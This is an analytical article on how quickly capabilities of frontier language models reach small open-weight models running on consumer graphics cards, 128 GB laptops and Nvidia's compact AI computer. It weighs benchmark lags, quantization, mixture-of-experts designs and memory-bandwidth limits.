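So the event that traders gave a 35 percent chance happened, though only just in time if "GPT-4" meant the November 2023 version. The 13 percent event arguably happened as well, since Phi-4 came out 19 days before the deadline. Two prices are too few to show that the traders were badly calibrated, but both implied that the event would probably happen later than it did.

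They were more confident about open models of any size. In the same listing, they put 88 percent of the probability for an open model beating GPT-4 in the second half of 2024. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether a GPT-4-level model would be downloadable before 2025, resolved yes on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. That model takes about 220 GB at 4 bits.

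Several such questions were hard to settle. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT4* required a win on "at least X" benchmarks and left X to be specified later. In another Manifold question, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a delay of about two years between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, although their releases were only 16 months apart. A later market, Manifold's *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?*, had better rules. It named example benchmarks, required comparable scores on most of them and let the judge discount compromised ones. Traders gave 2026 a 68 percent probability.

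The number of parameters needed for roughly this level of ability fell from 1.8 trillion in GPT-4 to 14 billion in Phi-4, 21 months later. It halved about every three months, close to the three and a half months in the study Osman cited. Part of the reduction was easy to achieve because OpenAI had not tried to make GPT-4 small. By December 2024, according to Erdil, even the frontier models were about ten times smaller than GPT-4.

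### Epoch AI's consumer-card study

In 2025 Epoch AI turned this kind of dating into a general measure. For the best gaming card of each period, it searched public leaderboards for the strongest open-weight models that fit entirely in the card's memory. The limit was 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090.

For each model it collected scores on GPQA Diamond, LMArena, the Intelligence Index and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. It preferred independent test results to the developers' own, which tend to be slightly higher. It fitted one straight line through the best small models over time and another through the frontier models, and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

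| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (2025 version) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came out in December 2024 and scored 75 on GPQA Diamond. In July 2025 LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 and scored 74. o1 also led narrowly on MMLU-Pro (84 to 82) and on the Intelligence Index of the time (52 to 51). So about seven months after o1's release, a card costing under $2,500 could run a model that scored within two points of it on all three. By then, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87 on GPQA Diamond.

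The agreement between the three shorter lags is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Intelligence Index included both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. LMArena is the only measure in the study based on what users prefer, and its lag is by far the longest.

The straight lines can't continue for long either. On LMArena the small models gained 125 points a year and the frontier models 80. An average lag of 12.4 months at 80 points a year is a gap of about 83 points, which would close in less than two years. After that the small models would be ahead of the frontier, which is impossible because the frontier is by definition the best models of any size.

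Better cards explain little of the progress. In April 2025, the highest GPQA Diamond score among models below the 40-billion-parameter limit was 69, achieved by Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that also fits easily on the older RTX 4090. Epoch AI's method slightly understates what people can run because it excludes models that keep some parameters in slower memory.

### The lag in 2026

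The study's data end in August 2025. Epoch AI's capabilities index can be used to track the lag after that date, because it puts models from different years on the same scale. The table pairs each of three small open models with the most recent record-setting frontier model it had caught up with.

| Small open model | Score | Frontier model at about the same level | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
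| Phi-4, December 2024 | 131.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | 6 months |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 136.8 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 136.6 | 11 months |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | 145.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | 12 months |

On this scale the lag doubled. The frontier also sped up, from about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared to 14 a year afterwards. These comparisons are rough because the margin of error on each score is often three points or more, which is at least two and a half months of progress at the current pace. The index also leaves out some of the strongest small models, such as Qwen3.5 27B.

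The Intelligence Index gives a more favourable picture. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, and the leaders were 15 points ahead. Its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called this "truly astonishing" because it was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.7 trillion parameters. Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks* reports that the index was version 4.1.1 and that the previous model, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 38.

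Claude Opus 5 led at the time with 61 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The article does not name the index version, but its scores for older models match version 4.1, so the gap was about nine points. The lag was roughly four months or more, because GPT-5.5, a model from April, had already scored 55 on version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

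Osman forecast that an RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2 by late 2027. GLM 5.2 scored 53 on this index, and a model that fits the card came within a point of that about two months after his talk. His date looks conservative by this measure too.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same model, at the same setting, a score of 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index, which uses harder tests. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released on 20 November 2026, also scored 20. According to a post archived by The Code, Claude Opus 5 dropped from 61 to 51 when Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 53. Qwen's 52 from August does not mean that a gaming card had caught up with the frontier models that scored 53, because the two scores come from different tests.

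### Where the method can mislead

How far small models lag behind the frontier varies by benchmark. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for specific tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. In an extreme example from its data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B, from August 2025, scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, one point above the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which puts it nine months behind the frontier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 against Claude's 77, about the level of Claude 2.1 from November 2023, which puts it 20 months behind.

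Test questions can also leak into training data. In the comments on Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, a trader pointed out that a 13-billion-parameter model had already matched GPT-4's 86.4 percent through "clear data contamination". In January 2024, Interconnects' *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's* argued that matching GPT-4's scores would be only a first step towards matching it in conversation.

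A tie can also mislead when two models have different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 at its medium setting, both of which scored 42 overall. Qwen scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A small model has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning does not make up for it. Such a model may have caught up for people who want help with code, but probably not for those who ask it about history without web search.

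Saturated tests also make small models look closer to the frontier than they are, because the leading models' scores level off once they have nearly mastered a test. Between o1 and GPT-5, the frontier score on MMLU-Pro rose only from 84 to 87, while the best small models climbed from 71 to 82. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped three tests for this reason, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Harder tests separate the models again, but switching to them breaks the series of scores that forecasters use to measure the lag.

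Small models also improve through distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek retrained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on the output of its own large reasoning model, R1. The Qwen model's score rose from 47 to 62 on GPQA Diamond and from 26 to 41 on the Intelligence Index of the time, with no change in the number of parameters. The distilled model came out in the same week as R1.

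Distillation helps explain a short lag, but it also makes the lag depend on access to the leading models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and that the Treasury secretary threatened sanctions. If companies or governments cut off access, the lag could grow even if chips and training methods kept improving. Developers could still train open models on data from other open models. Thinking Machines, for example, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 to train its first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

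A forecast from the lag also assumes that a few companies will keep choosing to publish their models' parameters. In April 2026 the two strongest model families below 32 billion parameters came from Alibaba and Google. Alibaba alone produced the jump from 38 to 52 points that summer, so the lag measured in August would have been much longer if the company had kept that model to itself.

None of these scores reflect how long the tasks would take on a home machine. Over the whole index, Artificial Analysis recorded Qwen3.8 27B reading 9.87 billion tokens and writing 128 million, or 77 read for each one written. A task took 28.8 minutes on data-centre services at 64 tokens a second, which comes to about 110,000 tokens written and, at the same ratio, 8.5 million read. An M5 Max laptop would need at least about 44 minutes to write that many tokens and, by the prefill formula, almost three hours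 to read all the input.

Much of that input is repeated, because an agent rereads its growing history at every step, and the computer can reuse stored results for the repeated part. If 95 percent is reusable, the reading takes less than ten minutes. But the stored results have to stay in memory. Epoch AI's limits for gaming cards assume a context of 8,000 tokens, and at its rate a history of 100,000 tokens would need about 75 GB, although designs vary a lot. So a card can hold a model whose score matches the frontier of a few months ago and still be poorly suited to the long tasks on which the model got that score.

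### From a lag to a date

In July 2026 the blogger solresol applied the method to Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its cybersecurity skills, predicting that other companies' frontier models would have similar abilities by the end of 2026. Open-weight models would follow 4 to 8 months later, a figure solresol attributes to the UK AI Security Institute, and models with these abilities would run on consumer graphics cards 10 to 20 months after that. These steps give a date between February 2028 and April 2029, and solresol settles on 2028, "but maybe as late as 2029".

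The last step has the weakest support. The post notes that the models people can run on a gaming PC in 2026, such as Gemma 4 31B, are better than GPT-4o, which was then about two years old. But earlier small models had already passed GPT-4o. Phi-4 did so on Epoch AI's index after seven months and Gemma 3 27B on LMArena after ten. Adding Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months to the same starting point gives a forecast of the second half of 2027. The two forecasts use the same method but differ by up to almost two years because they measure the lag differently.

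The blogger's distinction between features and dependability may partly justify the longer estimate. A home machine may be able to do something a year or so after frontier models can, but not do it reliably until later. Benchmark averages don't separate the two. However, the blogger says the site's past forecasts have consistently been too conservative.

It is riskier still to assume that the lag will shrink to nothing. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that it would, starting from a plot of how long open models took to match closed ones on the Intelligence Index. That date has passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

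### What a short lag means for policy

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why AI can spread quickly while the leaders stay ahead. In their account, the cost of training falls as chips and methods improve. This has an access effect, because more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because everyone gets more from the same budget. The companies with the largest budgets therefore keep reaching new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

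The same thing happens with gaming cards. Between December 2024 and April 2026, the best small open models in the table above improved by 14 points on Epoch AI's index, enough to match the best model in the world a year earlier. The frontier rose by 22 points over the same period, so the gap widened by 8 points.

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that because the largest developers reach new capabilities first, those developers should test their models for emerging risks, share what they learn and decide carefully what to release. Because the capabilities later become widely available, they also argue that governments should use the lag to build defences and monitor how the capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI, a lag of less than a year complicates the options for regulation and makes it hard for a company to keep a commercial advantage without continually improving its models.

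The blogger solresol argues that control becomes impossible once a dangerous model runs on a gaming PC, since people can smuggle a graphics card in a suitcase and share the model through BitTorrent. Solresol expects 2028 to be a very bad year for routers and other connected devices made before 2026. But none of the four measures in Epoch AI's study tests whether a model can attack software, so the study's lag of 6 to 12 months may not apply here. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities includes models too large for a gaming card, so the lag for models that fit on one is presumably longer.

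## The 128 GB laptop, 2024 to 2026: better models on the same memory

Epoch AI's study of gaming cards switched to a card with more memory partway through, so hardware accounts for a little of the progress it measured. Apple's top laptop is a cleaner test because its maximum memory did not change. The MacBook Pro with the M3 Max chip went on sale in November 2023 with up to 128 GB of unified memory, and cost about $4,700 with that much. The M4 Max version of October 2024 and the M5 Max version of March 2026 had the same maximum, though memory bandwidth rose from 400 GB/s to 546 and then to 614.

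### Five snapshots of one laptop

A May 2026 community article on Hugging Face identifies the best open-weight model that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at each of five dates over two years. To qualify, a model had to be released by that date, fit in 128 GB at a usable precision (usually 4 bits per parameter), and generate at least five tokens a second on the newest MacBook Pro of the time. The best model was the one with the highest score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

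| Date | Bandwidth | Best model | Parameters | Size in memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 400 GB/s | Llama 3 70B | 70 billion, all active | about 40 GB | 10 |
| October 2024 | 400 GB/s | Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 billion, all active | about 40 GB | 16 |
| March 2025 | 546 GB/s | Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion, all active | about 40 GB | 14 |
| October 2025 | 546 GB/s | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion, 5.1 billion active | 63 GB | 33 |
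| May 2026 | 614 GB/s | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion, 13 billion active | 81 GB | 47 |

The score rose 4.7-fold in 24 months, which the author converts into a doubling every 10.7 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the score would have reached only 20.

The article attributes the whole gain to software and model design, and measurements on the older laptop support this. DwarfStar, a program built mainly to run DeepSeek V4 Flash on personal machines, comes with speed tests for both the M3 Max and the M5 Max. On the M3 Max, the model generated 27 tokens a second after a short prompt and 21 after a prompt of about 11,700 tokens, compared with 34 and 26 on the M5 Max. Somebody who bought the older laptop in 2023 could therefore run the best model of May 2026 at four to five times the required speed. The M5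 Max had 54 percent more memory bandwidth but generated tokens only 21 to 28 percent faster. Its advantage was larger in prefill, where it processed the long prompt in 25 seconds, compared with 47 on the M3 Max.

Owners did start using more of the memory they already had. In 2024 the best model took up 40 GB of the 128 GB. Bandwidth would have limited a dense model that filled 120 GB to about three tokens a second on the M3 Max, which is below the article's cut-off. The remaining memory was therefore useful mainly for long contexts and other programs. The last two models in the table fill half and nearly two thirds of the memory.

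### Checking the trend

The March 2025 entry breaks the study's own rule. Qwen 2.5 72B had scored 16 and still ran on the laptop, so the best score can't have fallen to 14. Epoch AI's capabilities index also puts Qwen 2.5 72B ahead of the March entry, Llama 3.3 70B, by 130 points to 126 (Epoch AI, *Qwen2.5-72B* and *Llama 3.3 70B*). Alibaba released a better model than either, the dense reasoning model QwQ 32B, on 5 March 2025. Dataconomy gives its score as an estimated 20 on the study's index as it stood in April 2026. With that correction the series runs 10, 16, 20, 33, 47, and the jump in October 2025 shrinks from 19 points to 13.

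The doubling time is a bigger problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index is a weighted average of test results, so its maximum is 100. Going from 10 to 20 on such a scale is a different kind of achievement from going from 40 to 80, and a model that scores 60 can never double. The author also gets the extrapolation wrong. Starting from 47, one doubling every 10.7 months gives

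47 × 2^(12 ÷ 10.7) ≈ 102

by May 2027, which is above the maximum. The article puts the figure at "roughly 75", which would need a doubling every 18 months, and gives no reason for the slower pace.

The proportional gain between the same models depends heavily on the scale. In *Llama 3-70B*, Epoch AI scores that model at 122 on its capabilities index, and it scores gpt-oss-120b at 140. That is a rise of about a seventh, while the Intelligence Index score more than tripled. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together on one scale. Ratios mean little on this scale too, but the laptop's gain in points can be compared with the frontier's. The laptop's best model gained about 18 points between May 2024 and October 2025, and the frontier gained about 17 at the rates Epoch AI measured. The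 laptop therefore kept pace with the frontier over those 17 months but did not catch up.

Nobody will be able to check whether the laptop reaches 75 in May 2027, because the tests have changed. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index and added tests that involve long documents and complicated office work. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, an Artificial Analysis comparison from around that time, gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 12, down from 33 on version 4.0. The laptop study had warned that another change to the index was likely.

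The scores also come from full-precision models, which Artificial Analysis tests on data-centre services, while the laptop runs compressed versions. The author estimates that a dense model loses one to three points at 4 bits, and that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which needs stronger compression to fit, loses a little more. Flash scored only one point higher than the runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, so it is unclear which would score higher on the laptop.

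The cut-off of five tokens a second is also lenient, since a 20,000-token reasoning answer would take 67 minutes at that speed. This is a weakness in the rule more than in the result, because the models at the end of the series run much faster than that.

### Large models with few active parameters

The first technique behind the gain is the mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model has separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network, called the router, that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from August 2026, has 48 layers with 512 experts each, and the router picks ten per layer for each token, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running models. The computer doesn't use the other 502 until the router picks them for a later token.

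Reading only the active parameters for each token suits a 128 GB laptop, which has a lot of fairly slow memory. At about 4 bits, gpt-oss-120b's 5.1 billion active parameters take up about 2.8 GB. The M4 Max can read that almost 200 times a second, which limits the model to almost 200 tokens a second. The laptop study gives an actual speed of 40 to 60 tokens a second, compared with 8 to 12 for a dense 70-billion-parameter model on the same chip. So gpt-oss-120b ran about five times as fast as the dense model with 1.7 times as many parameters, even though it reached less than a third of its maximum speed. OpenAI originally published the model in a 4-bit format, so people at home run the same parameters that Artificial Analysis tested.

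DeepSeek V4 Flash was harder to fit because its 284 billion parameters take up about 153 GB at 4 bits. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, got it down to 81 GB. His file stores the routed experts in about 2 bits per parameter and keeps the parts that process every token, such as the attention layers and shared experts, at about 8 bits. The average is 2.3 bits.

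The method works because the routed experts make up most of the model's size but each processes only a small share of the tokens, whereas an error in a shared part would affect every token. Sanfilippo built DwarfStar around this file in about a week, with a lot of help from GPT-5.5. He wrote that it was the first time he had used a local model for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT. This is one expert user's opinion of his own program, but he had been trying local models for years without using one for such work.

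Compression measurably degrades a model's output. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, a guide from a company that distributes compressed models, includes a test of how often a compressed version picks the same next token as the original.

| Approximate precision of the experts | File size | Same next token as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 72.5 GB | 77% |
| 2 bits | 79 GB | 83% |
| 3 bits | 90 GB | 88% |
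| 4 bits | 111 GB | 92% |
| 8 bits | 188 GB | 94% |

These figures don't translate into benchmark points, because a different token is not always a worse one. But agreement falls more steeply at lower bit widths. Going from 8 bits to 4 saves 77 GB and lowers agreement by two percentage points, while going from 3 bits to 1 saves less than 18 GB and lowers it by 11.

DwarfStar can run DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits on two 128 GB MacBooks joined by a cable, with half of the layers on each. In its tests, two M5 Max machines processed a prompt of about 64,000 tokens 1.85 times as fast as one machine did. They generated text 19 percent more slowly, because each token has to pass through both laptops in turn.

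### Reasoning in a small model

The laptop's score barely depended on using 2-bit experts. Two days before DeepSeek V4 Flash came out, Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, a dense model that takes up 15 GB at 4 bits. It scored 46, one point below the laptop's score with 2-bit experts, and left 113 GB of memory free.

Small dense models improved largely through reasoning training. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, let it write out long attempts, and adjust its parameters to favour the successful ones. The model learns to work through a problem before answering, which raises its scores without adding parameters. gpt-oss-120b is also a reasoning model, unlike the three earlier models in the laptop series. The October 2025 leap therefore reflects both reasoning and the mixture of experts, but the article credits only the mixture of experts. QwQ 32B, a dense model, shows that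 reasoning was already raising scores on the same hardware seven months earlier.

On version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives Qwen3.8 27B, the successor from August 2026, 10 points without reasoning, 16 at the low setting and 20 at the highest, all with the same parameters. An average task takes 13 minutes without reasoning and 29 at the highest setting, on data-centre hardware. On a home machine, then, reasoning requires more speed rather than more memory. A 15 GB dense model can generate at most 27 tokens a second on the M3 Max and 41 on the M5 Max, so the M5 Max's higher bandwidth shortens the wait for a hard question even though it doesn't change which models fit.

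Reasoning explains only part of the improvement. Artificial Analysis also publishes a Progress Index, which combines all its tests into one estimate of general ability so that older and newer models can be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists Qwen3.8 27B at 262 with reasoning switched off, and its *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* lists gpt-oss-120b at 240 with reasoning set to high. The newer model scores higher without reasoning and with less than a quarter of the parameters, so better training data and methods must also have contributed a good deal.

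### The same laptop in late 2026

The study ends in May 2026, and the laptop's best model changed again within months. At the end of July, DeepSeek released an updated V4 Flash with 304 billion parameters, which Willison reported at 50 on the version of the index then in use. At the same compression as its predecessor, it would need about 87 GB. Qwen3.8 27B followed in August with 52 points. According to Artificial Analysis, an index update that month had raised Claude Opus 5 to 63, so Qwen3.8 27B trailed it by 11 points, not nine.

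The Progress Index makes it possible to continue the series across the changes of test.

| Model that fits on the 128 GB laptop | Released | Size in memory | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 63 GB | 240 |
| Gemma 4 31B | spring 2026 | 17 GB | 254 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | 19 GB | 261 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | August 2026 | about 15 GB | 303 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | 90 to 111 GB | 320 |

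The best open-weight model of any size, Kimi K3.1 Pro with 2.8 trillion parameters, scores 341 in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. The laptop's best model scores 21 points lower, a gap about as large as Qwen3.8 27B's gain from raising its reasoning from the low setting to the highest. These are also full-precision scores, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has to run at 3 or 4 bits to fit on the laptop.

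DeepSeek's line held first place in May but no longer fits on the laptop. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324, but its 552 billion parameters take up about 157 GB even with the 2-bit recipe. Further progress on the laptop depends on developers continuing to publish models small enough to fit, which the "Flash" label does not guarantee.

### Experts on the disk and on the graphics card

A model doesn't have to fit in memory if the computer can fetch the parts it needs in time. In March 2026 the software executive Dan Woods ran Qwen3.5 397B, which takes up 209 GB, on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory. *Flash-MoE* (Sharma, 2026) reports that it generated 5.5 tokens a second. The model uses 17 billion active parameters per token, or about 9 GB at that file's precision. Reading all of them from the drive for every token would require almost 50 GB/s, several times what a laptop drive delivers. Either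 many of the experts were already in memory, or the program used fewer or smaller experts than the full model does.

DwarfStar streams from disk in a more conventional way. It keeps the parts that every token needs in memory, along with a cache of recently used experts, and reads from the drive only when the router picks an expert that isn't there. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on a 64 GB MacBook, the developers suggest a 32 GB cache. Prefill works well this way because the program can load an expert once and apply it to every prompt token that needs it. Writing slows down more, since each new token may need experts that are still on the drive. DwarfStar can also stream the much larger DeepSeek V4 Pro on a 128 GB laptop, but its developers warn that this is slow and recommend it only for occasional work.

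Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a part that suits the disk much better, a lookup table that holds 51 billion of its roughly 176 billion parameters. The model converts the last three tokens into an address and reads 16 short rows from there, about 2.7 KB in all. At 36 tokens a second, that is less than 100 KB of useful data a second, which any drive can supply. A model page on Hugging Face describes an 85 GB version running at that speed on an M5 Max with only 64 GB of memory, since 39 GB of the file stays on the disk. Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports about 20 tokens a second on an AMD machine with 128 GB of unified memory and about 218 GB/s of bandwidth. The part of the model that needed fast memory took up 54.5 GB there, and the table 38.4 GB.

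On desktop PCs, expert caching keeps the experts that the model uses most often in the graphics card's fast memory and leaves the rest in the PC's slower main memory. *A 35B MoE on a 16 GB GPU, without the offload tax* reports speeds for Laguna XS.2, a 33-billion-parameter model with about 3 billion active. The model wrote 119 tokens a second with every expert on the card and about 100 with 60 percent of them there, while a simpler way of splitting the work reached only 66. The faster method spends less time starting and stopping because it runs all the calculations for a token as one job, while the simpler one splits them into 40, one for each layer.

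### Drafting tokens ahead

Speculative decoding lets a model generate several tokens each time it reads its active parameters. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the predictions up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own token, so the text is the same as if it had generated it alone. In multi-token prediction, a small extra part of the large model makes the predictions, so no separate model is needed.

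If each guess is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the draft contains k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − p^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

With five guesses that are each right 80 percent of the time, this gives 3.7 tokens per pass, and at 50 percent it gives 2. The actual gain is smaller, because drafting takes time and a pass that checks six tokens takes longer than a pass that writes one. Unsloth measured Qwen3.8-Flash-Next running 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast with multi-token prediction, and on a workstation card the speed rose from 100 to 170 tokens a second.

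Laptops benefit less from it. Unsloth notes that the gains shrink on machines with lower bandwidth, such as older Macs. DwarfStar's developers call their version of multi-token prediction a slight speedup at best. They also support a separate draft model from DeepSeek, which proposes up to five tokens, and found that it helps most with predictable text such as code and can slow down other text. The mixture-of-experts design is probably part of the reason. A dense model reads the same amount of memory to check five tokens as to write one, but in a mixture of experts each guessed token may need different experts, so the computer has to read more per pass.

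### A 125-billion-parameter model on a 12 GB card

Strata, a program by the developer Niko1221, combines most of these techniques. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, tried it out. Strata runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a PC with 32 GB of ordinary memory and an RTX 5070, a 12 GB gaming card that launched at $549 in 2025. By Epoch AI's method, that card holds a model of about 10 billion parameters, but the main part of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion. According to the project, the model writes 50 to 90 tokens a second, depending on precision.

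The lookup table, about 29 GB, stays on the solid-state drive. The full set of experts normally sits in the PC's ordinary memory, and the graphics card holds copies of the popular ones. (Hackaday writes that each token needs ten of the model's 24,576 experts, but the router picks ten in each of the 48 layers, so the number is 480.)

The decode formula shows how such a speed is possible. The RTX 5070 reads its memory at 672 GB/s, and two channels of DDR5 deliver 102 GB/s. With 6 billion active parameters, the maximum speed depends on the precision and on the share of the data read from the card's memory.

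| | About 2 bits | About 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main model | 31 GB | 68 GB |
| Bytes read per token | 1.5 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Ceiling if everything comes from ordinary memory | 68 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s |
| Ceiling if the card covers 25 percent | 86 tokens/s | 40 tokens/s |
| Ceiling if the card covers 60 percent | 138 tokens/s | 64 tokens/s |

The 4-bit version is too large for a PC with 32 GB. Even the 2-bit version leaves almost no memory for the operating system unless some of the experts stay on the graphics card or the drive. At 2 bits, the card has room for perhaps a quarter of the experts after storing the shared parts and the context. If the model used all its experts equally, the card would supply a quarter of the expert weights being read. Caching the most-used experts there should raise that share, and multi-token prediction adds speed. So 50 to 90 tokens a second is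 plausible, and most of that speed comes from the small number of active parameters.

Output quality is lower on the PC because model files this small produce the same next token as the original model only about 80 percent of the time. Hackaday's writer found that the model gave confused answers about who had founded the site, and that adjusting its settings only led to similar errors about other facts. It was better at spotting faults in code. Installing it took some work because of conflicts between compiler versions.

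### What a forecaster could have known in 2024

A forecaster in May 2024 who had the exact specifications of the next two MacBook Pros would have correctly calculated that the maximum speed of Llama 3 70B would rise from 10 tokens a second to 15 by 2026. But that forecast was almost irrelevant to what people ran on the laptop two years later.

Mixtures of experts were already known, and the French company Mistral had published a popular one, Mixtral 8x7B, in December 2023. The decode formula already implied that a laptop with 128 GB of memory and 400 GB/s of bandwidth was much better suited to these models than to dense ones. A careful forecaster could have predicted that it would one day run a model of more than 100 billion parameters at tens of tokens a second, but could not have worked out from the specifications when somebody would publish a good one. That took until August 2025.

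Speculative decoding was also public, since researchers at Google had described it in 2022, and a forecaster could have allowed for a speedup of less than twofold. Programs such as llama.cpp already offered 2-bit files. But forecasters could learn how much accuracy a model keeps at 2 bits, and how unevenly it uses its experts, only by testing the trained model, and these models did not yet exist. Streaming and caching are old ideas in computing that became worthwhile for language models once most of a model's parameters were idle at any given moment.

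Reasoning training was the hardest change to foresee. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model in September 2024, four months after the series begins, and nobody could have predicted it from chip specifications. Reasoning training also made a 15 GB model nearly as good as an 81 GB one. Someone who ignored the chips and extrapolated the lag between small models and the frontier would have captured this effect without knowing it was coming.

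## Nvidia's desktop AI computer: what was announced and what shipped

Nvidia announced its small desktop computer for AI nine months before selling it, with specifications, a date and a price. It provides a different kind of test from Apple's laptops because readers can compare Nvidia's roadmap with the machine it sold.

### The announcement

At the CES trade show on 6 January 2025, Nvidia (2025) presented Project DIGITS, a computer small enough to hold in one hand. Its chip, the GB10, combines a 20-core main processor with a graphics processor from the same Blackwell generation as the RTX 5090. Nvidia said the machine would have 128 GB of unified memory and perform up to one petaflop, or 1,000 trillion operations a second, at 4-bit precision. It would run models of up to 200 billion parameters, and two linked machines would run models of up to 405 billion, the size of Meta's largest Llama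 3.1. Sales would start in May at $3,000. In the small print, Nvidia noted that it offered many of its products "on a when-and-if-available basis" and that its statements were not a commitment.

Nvidia did not say how fast the memory was, and its press release did not name the type. Four days later, BigDATAwire's *Inside Nvidia's New Desktop AI Box, 'Project DIGITS'* (2025) reported that it was LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in thin laptops. Photographs showed a tiny box with no visible fan vents, so BigDATAwire inferred that it could not give off much heat. Because a chip that gives off little heat is rarely very fast, the machine would probably be cool and quiet, not "a screamer". The chip that shipped draws 140 watts, which supports that inference.

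Most early criticism was about the petaflop performance figure. Raja Koduri, a veteran designer of graphics chips, advised people to "divide flops by 4 and multiply dollars by 2", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's $3,000 mini AI supercomputer draws scorn from Raja Koduri* (2025). Dividing by four converts the figure from 4-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Tiny Corp, which sells AI computers starting at $15,000, called the figure marketing and said 4-bit precision was "unusable".

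A footnote in Nvidia's later specification sheet describes the petaflop as theoretical and dependent on sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. In *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, an owner measured about 1,015 trillion operations a second when two of every four parameters were zero, and 511 trillion when none were. Open-weight models rarely come with half their parameters set to zero, so the usual figure for running them is about half a petaflop. Tiny Corp's other complaint, about 4-bit precision, has held up poorly, since OpenAI chose a 4-bit format for gpt-oss-120b seven months later.

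### Guessing the missing number

A forecaster who knew the memory type could have narrowed the bandwidth down considerably. LPDDR5X ran at about 8,533 million transfers a second, and the comparable chips of the time had a bus of either 256 or 512 bits. The bandwidth formula then gives 273 or 546 GB/s. For Llama 3.1 70B, which takes up 43 GB at about 4 bits, these are the consequences:

| Assumed memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling with a 43 GB dense model |
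|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X, 256-bit bus | 273 GB/s | 6.3 tokens/s |
| LPDDR5X, 512-bit bus | 546 GB/s | 12.7 tokens/s |
| The stacked memory of data-centre cards | about 8,000 GB/s | 186 tokens/s |

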